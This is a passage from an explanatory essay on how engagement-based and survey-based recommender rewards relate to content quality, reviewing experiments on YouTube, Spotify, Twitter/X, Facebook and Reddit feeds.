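The survey-based reward improves on engagement alone by removing the version that doesn't deliver what it promises, but it doesn't penalise the false claim in the other version. That video's reward is now 4.1 times that of the doctor's video, up from 3.7 times under the engagement-only reward. EASQ could go wrong in a similar way. If a viewer answers "Satisfied" to the juice diet video and "Dissatisfied" to the doctor's unwelcome news, the pair trains the ranking branch to put the false video first.

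A viewer may be sincerely satisfied with an inaccurate video, so better response rates or a more accurate predictor of survey answers would not solve this problem. To mark the video down for inaccuracy, she would already have to know what she was watching it to learn. In the SlateQ simulations, Ie and colleagues made satisfaction depend entirely on an item's quality, but no survey can guarantee that link.

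YouTube acknowledges that people may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and says it still does not want to recommend them. Human evaluators therefore rate the quality of information in videos and channels, following published guidelines, with doctors and other experts helping on specialist topics. They consider the speaker's reputation, the expertise the subject requires, and whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful. YouTube then uses models trained on these ratings to assess every video on the site. It promotes authoritative sources on news and information and demotes what it calls borderline content, even when that content does well on clicks, watch time and surveys.

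Like FEBR, this system uses expert judgement, but the experts rate content instead of demonstrating whole viewing sessions. YouTube reports that after it began demoting borderline content in 2019, US watch time on such videos from recommendations outside users' subscriptions fell by 70 per cent. A fall that large suggests that the other signals had been promoting a good deal of this content. YouTube also says that demoting sensational tabloid videos raised total watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, so the quality rule may have been better for engagement than the engagement signals were. YouTube's explanation does not include the data behind either figure.

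The evaluators' authority scores matter mainly for news and information. For music and entertainment, YouTube considers signals such as clicks, watch time and surveys sufficient. If an accurate but dry lecture on volcanoes were treated as entertainment, its accuracy would help it little unless viewers also enjoyed it.

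## Tests of engagement ranking on real users

Researchers have measured the tone, sources and variety of what engagement-based recommenders show real people. These experiments compared feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement, or shelves of personalised suggestions, with simpler alternatives, but did not test reinforcement learning. The live SlateQ test did use reinforcement learning, but its results include no measure of quality.

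The experiments are still relevant to part of the argument about the two videos. A ranker that scores each post by the clicks, likes and replies it is expected to attract behaves much like a myopic recommender. If its choices are worse than the alternatives, high immediate engagement and low quality do go together on real platforms, and an agent that plans ahead has the same short-term incentive to choose low-quality content at every step. We can't tell from the experiments whether planning would overcome that incentive.

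### Personalised podcasts and narrower listening

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week experiment on 852,937 premium Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Every user's home screen offered ten podcasts to try. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural network picked podcasts that each user was likely to follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. The sole aim in both groups was to increase podcast listening, so the experiment changed the degree of personalisation and kept the objective fixed.

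Personalisation increased streams per user by 28.9 per cent, from about 0.077 to 0.099. The gain came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts.

To measure the diversity of one person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

−Σ s ln s,

where s is the share of her listening in each of 13 categories. A user who divides her time equally between comedy and true crime scores ln 2, or 0.69. If she listens only to comedy, she scores 0. Average entropy among podcast listeners was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations. That figure does not isolate a causal effect, because personalisation also changed who became a listener. A separate estimate for people who would have listened under either shelf shows a fall of 0.07. Some of the fall may come from the labels, since a podcast with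 one category tag produces less entropy than a podcast with three.

Listeners' category shares also became less alike. A measure of how far each listener's shares differ from the average rose by 6 per cent, from 0.710 to 0.753.

These results don't show that the podcasts got worse. Entropy depends only on how a user divides her listening among categories. If she switches from a mixture of celebrity gossip and careless health advice to only well-researched history, her diversity falls but the expert-rated quality of her listening rises. The opposite change is just as possible. The experiment is strong evidence that matching individual tastes increases engagement, but nobody rated the podcasts, so the effect on quality is unknown.

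### What Twitter users thought of the tweets they got

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets from each of 806 American Twitter users. One set contained the first ten tweets in the user's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged all the tweets in random order. The study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

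| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
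| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, these sizes roughly mean that a tweet picked at random from the engagement timeline would be angrier than one from the chronological timeline 63 per cent of the time. The reader would welcome it more than the chronological tweet 52 per cent of the time, or 45 per cent if both tweets were political.

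Engagement ranking matched what people want only very slightly, and for political tweets it did worse than no ranking. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' picture of a platform that learns from impulsive reactions. The implications for expert-rated quality are less clear, because an angry, partisan tweet may be accurate and important, and the participants did not check facts.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty she had judged. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement timeline.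 Ranking by stated preferences is also a form of personalisation, and here it may have matched participants' politics more closely than engagement ranking did.

The simulated timeline avoided most of this problem when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. The small pool may also have made the problem look worse than it is. Engagement ranking had selected about half of the twenty tweets, and a platform with millions to choose from could look for civil ones from the other side.

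### News on X: similar sources, much less of it

An audit of the same platform later that year seems to point the other way. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed 243 users of X (formerly Twitter) for three weeks. The first week was only for observation. In the second, a browser extension randomly assigned each participant to see only the algorithmic or only the chronological timeline, and in the third it switched them to the other.

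The audit used source-quality ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that evaluates news outlets. It gives each of 2,796 sources a reliability score from 0 to 64 and a political slant score from −42 to +42. Every link receives its outlet's score, so a newspaper's least reliable article counts the same as its most reliable one. A tweet without a link to a listed source gets no score.

| Measure | Algorithmic week compared with chronological week |
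|---|---|
| Share of tweets with a news link | 0.94%, against 3.26% |
| Extremity of the sources (distance from the political centre) | 1.2 points lower |
| Match between the sources' slant and the user's politics | Lower |
| Reliability of the sources | No statistically significant difference |
| Tweets loaded | About 709 more per user |
| Satisfaction with the platform, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.21, against 3.23 (no significant difference) |

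Wang and colleagues expected the algorithm to favour unreliable, extreme and like-minded sources. They found no evidence that it favoured unreliable sources, and they found evidence that it did not favour extreme or like-minded ones. Their abstract describes the algorithmic news as "slightly more reliable", but their test of reliability does not support this. The "higher quality" in the paper's title therefore means that the news was more politically moderate and matched the user's views less closely.

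This is weak evidence against a simple version of the claim that engagement ranking lowers quality. Participants loaded roughly 1,450 tweets in a week of using the algorithmic feed, so they saw only about 14 news links on average. A reliability score averaged over so few links is noisy, and the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The quantity of news matters as well as its average quality. Suppose that both timelines link to sources with an average reliability of 40. In a thousand tweets, the chronological timeline has 33 such links and the algorithmic one has 9, so the algorithmic timeline gives the user 24 fewer links to reasonably reliable journalism. Whether her feed as a whole is worse depends on the tweets that replaced them, which were not rated.

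A larger and more recently published experiment shows what did take their place. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the study, and several hundred also ran a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in each feed.

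| Type of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed. Moving users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement with the platform by 0.14 standard deviations and cut professional news to less than half its former share of the feed. Gauthier and colleagues did not rate the quality of individual posts, and some entertainment may be better than some news. But the feed became much worse if judged by how much journalism it contained.

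The studies appear to conflict over extremity mostly because they counted different things. Wang and colleagues scored only links to listed news sources, so an activist's post without a link did not affect their measure. Milli and colleagues' audit covered every political tweet in both samples and found that the engagement timeline was more partisan. Both findings can be true, because a feed can contain more moderate newspapers and more activists at the same time.

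### Trouble with the chronological yardstick

All three studies of Twitter compare the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. But the algorithm also affects the chronological feed, because it influences whom users follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off had no corresponding effect, because users kept following the same accounts. A comparison made after years of algorithmic recommendations may therefore understate the algorithm's effect.

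Recommendations thus had a lasting effect on what users chose to see, much as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, though the study doesn't show that X trained its ranker to exploit that effect.

A production ranker also uses much more than engagement predictions. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which chronological ranking showed people more low-quality content. In a 2020 experiment on Meta's platforms, chronological ranking increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. On Twitter, users in a long-term chronological group saw about 8 per cent more "marginally abusive" posts. In both cases, the algorithmic feed also used quality signals. If, for example, ranking by engagement lowers average quality by 0.2 points and the quality signals raise it by 0.3, the algorithmic feed's average quality is 0.1 points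 higher, and an outside observer may wrongly credit engagement for the improvement.

Looking only at the posts people saw can also mislead. Suppose half of engaging posts and half of unengaging posts are good, and a platform hides only the posts that are neither engaging nor good. Every unengaging post it shows is then good, but only half of the engaging ones are. Engagement and quality appear to conflict, although they are unrelated in the full catalogue.

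A post's position in the feed also affects engagement. In an experiment with 585 people on a simulated Reddit feed, *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40 per cent. A post with a 20 per cent chance of engagement at the top would have about a 13 per cent chance lower down. People's ratings of the post's quality, relevance and trustworthiness did not change significantly. A recommender that learns from engagement without correcting for position will therefore count some engagement caused by its own earlier rankings as evidence of merit.

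Low-quality engagement can also increase without personalisation. In June 2018, Reddit gave iPhone and iPad users a News tab, which showed popular posts from a chosen list of news communities without personalising them. Moehring (2022) used the launch as a natural experiment in *News Feeds and User Engagement*. More devices engaged with news afterwards, but low-quality engagement, as measured by votes on the site, increased relatively more.

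### Quality signals lose at first and win later

Platforms can test the effect of a quality signal by adding or removing it while leaving the rest of the ranker unchanged, which outsiders can't do. Cunningham and colleagues collected what is known about such tests at a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. They define a quality signal as a score for an item that does not depend on the viewer, such as a rating for informativeness or a prediction that a headline is clickbait.

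The result of a ranking test can depend on when it is measured. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranker with fewer quality signals. The biggest changes came from switching off the signals against clickbait and pages overloaded with advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

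YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had raised watch time above that of a comparison group.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a ranking change after one or two weeks of testing. If Facebook and YouTube had relied only on engagement in tests of that length, Facebook would probably have removed its quality signals and YouTube would probably have kept promoting tabloid videos. A short test limits what a company can learn, much as a short horizon limits an agent. Even a recommender with a discount factor close to 1 will lose its quality signals if the company judges each version on two weeks of engagement.

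These two tests give better evidence than any of the simulations that quality raises later engagement, but outsiders cannot check them. The Facebook figures come from leaked documents and a journalist's book, and the YouTube figures come from an engineer quoted in another book. Much of the other evidence from the workshop has not been published.

| Claim | Public evidence | Unpublished evidence |
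|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking holds people better than a chronological feed | Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, data from Twitter | Long-running tests at several platforms |
| Quality signals increase long-term retention | The Facebook and YouTube tests above | Participants' experience of many types of signal |
| Posts with high predicted engagement tend to have lower quality | Leaked Facebook analyses, studies of public posts | Reports from many participants |
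| Ranking by predicted survey answers helps retention | None known to Cunningham and colleagues | Correlations at several platforms |

The participants did not find a conflict between engagement and quality everywhere. Several reported that the conflict was stronger for political and health content, and two platforms besides Facebook said they ranked such content by different rules. Industry participants had an interest in presenting their companies' quality work as successful, but they also reported that engagement ranking creates the problem.

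The two tests are also limited because they cover only kinds of quality that users soon notice. Users who find that a headline was clickbait or that a page is mostly advertisements may leave disappointed. Users often cannot judge accuracy, so the tests give little reason to expect that accuracy also improves retention.

One leaked result suggests that users' judgements can sometimes help even there. In a 2020 test, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether it predicted users would say a post was worth their time. Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the test's effect on engagement.

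### Putting credible news into the feed

The most direct recent test of expert-rated quality added credible news to people's feeds and measured how they responded. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test alternative feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Of the 9,386 participants, a control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. The others received one of five alternatives, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between political camps.

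One alternative, Add News, inserted stories from 95 sources across the political spectrum that outside experts had rated as factual. It matched the stories to each user's topics of interest and let news take up to 15 per cent of the feed. The 1,444 people in this group therefore received both personalisation and source quality. If engagement depended only on close personal matching, there would be no reason to expect Add News to reduce it.

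Across all five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The estimates for Add News were in the same direction on each platform. X's own ranker therefore did not keep these users active for as long as it could have, and a feed with more credible news did not have to be less engaging.

The users liked Add News less than their normal feeds. Their answers to four questions about recent experiences on the platforms were 0.068 standard deviations worse than the control group's. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read and that posts from unfamiliar sources may have displaced posts that people valued. Expert-rated quality rose while users' own reports got worse, so a reward based on satisfaction surveys would have favoured removing the news.

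The expected benefits were also mixed. Add News, which put better sources in the feed, reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.044 standard deviations, but the researchers found no significant improvement in users' knowledge of the news.

Removing unpleasant posts may worsen users' experiences less than adding worthy ones. Another of the five alternatives promoted constructive posts and demoted insults, attacks and outrage. It reduced partisan hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, almost as much as Add News, and did not significantly worsen users' experiences. The study did not establish that the two alternatives differ in their effect on users' experiences, but a separate experiment produced a similar pattern.

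Northwestern University (2026) describes a comparison of an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that demoted toxic posts and extremely frequent posters. Over two months, the researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. The enjoyment result is more informative, because a feed designed to demote toxic posts would be expected to reduce exposure to them.

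Stray and colleagues' extension worked only on desktop computers, so a participant who disliked her new feed could have switched to her phone. The study would then have recorded a loss of time even if she used the platform just as much. It also couldn't measure how journalists and other creators would respond to a new ranking, because only a few thousand people saw the altered feeds and creators had no reason to change what they produced. If a whole platform promoted credible news, creators might produce more of it, or they might learn to imitate whatever gets high ratings.
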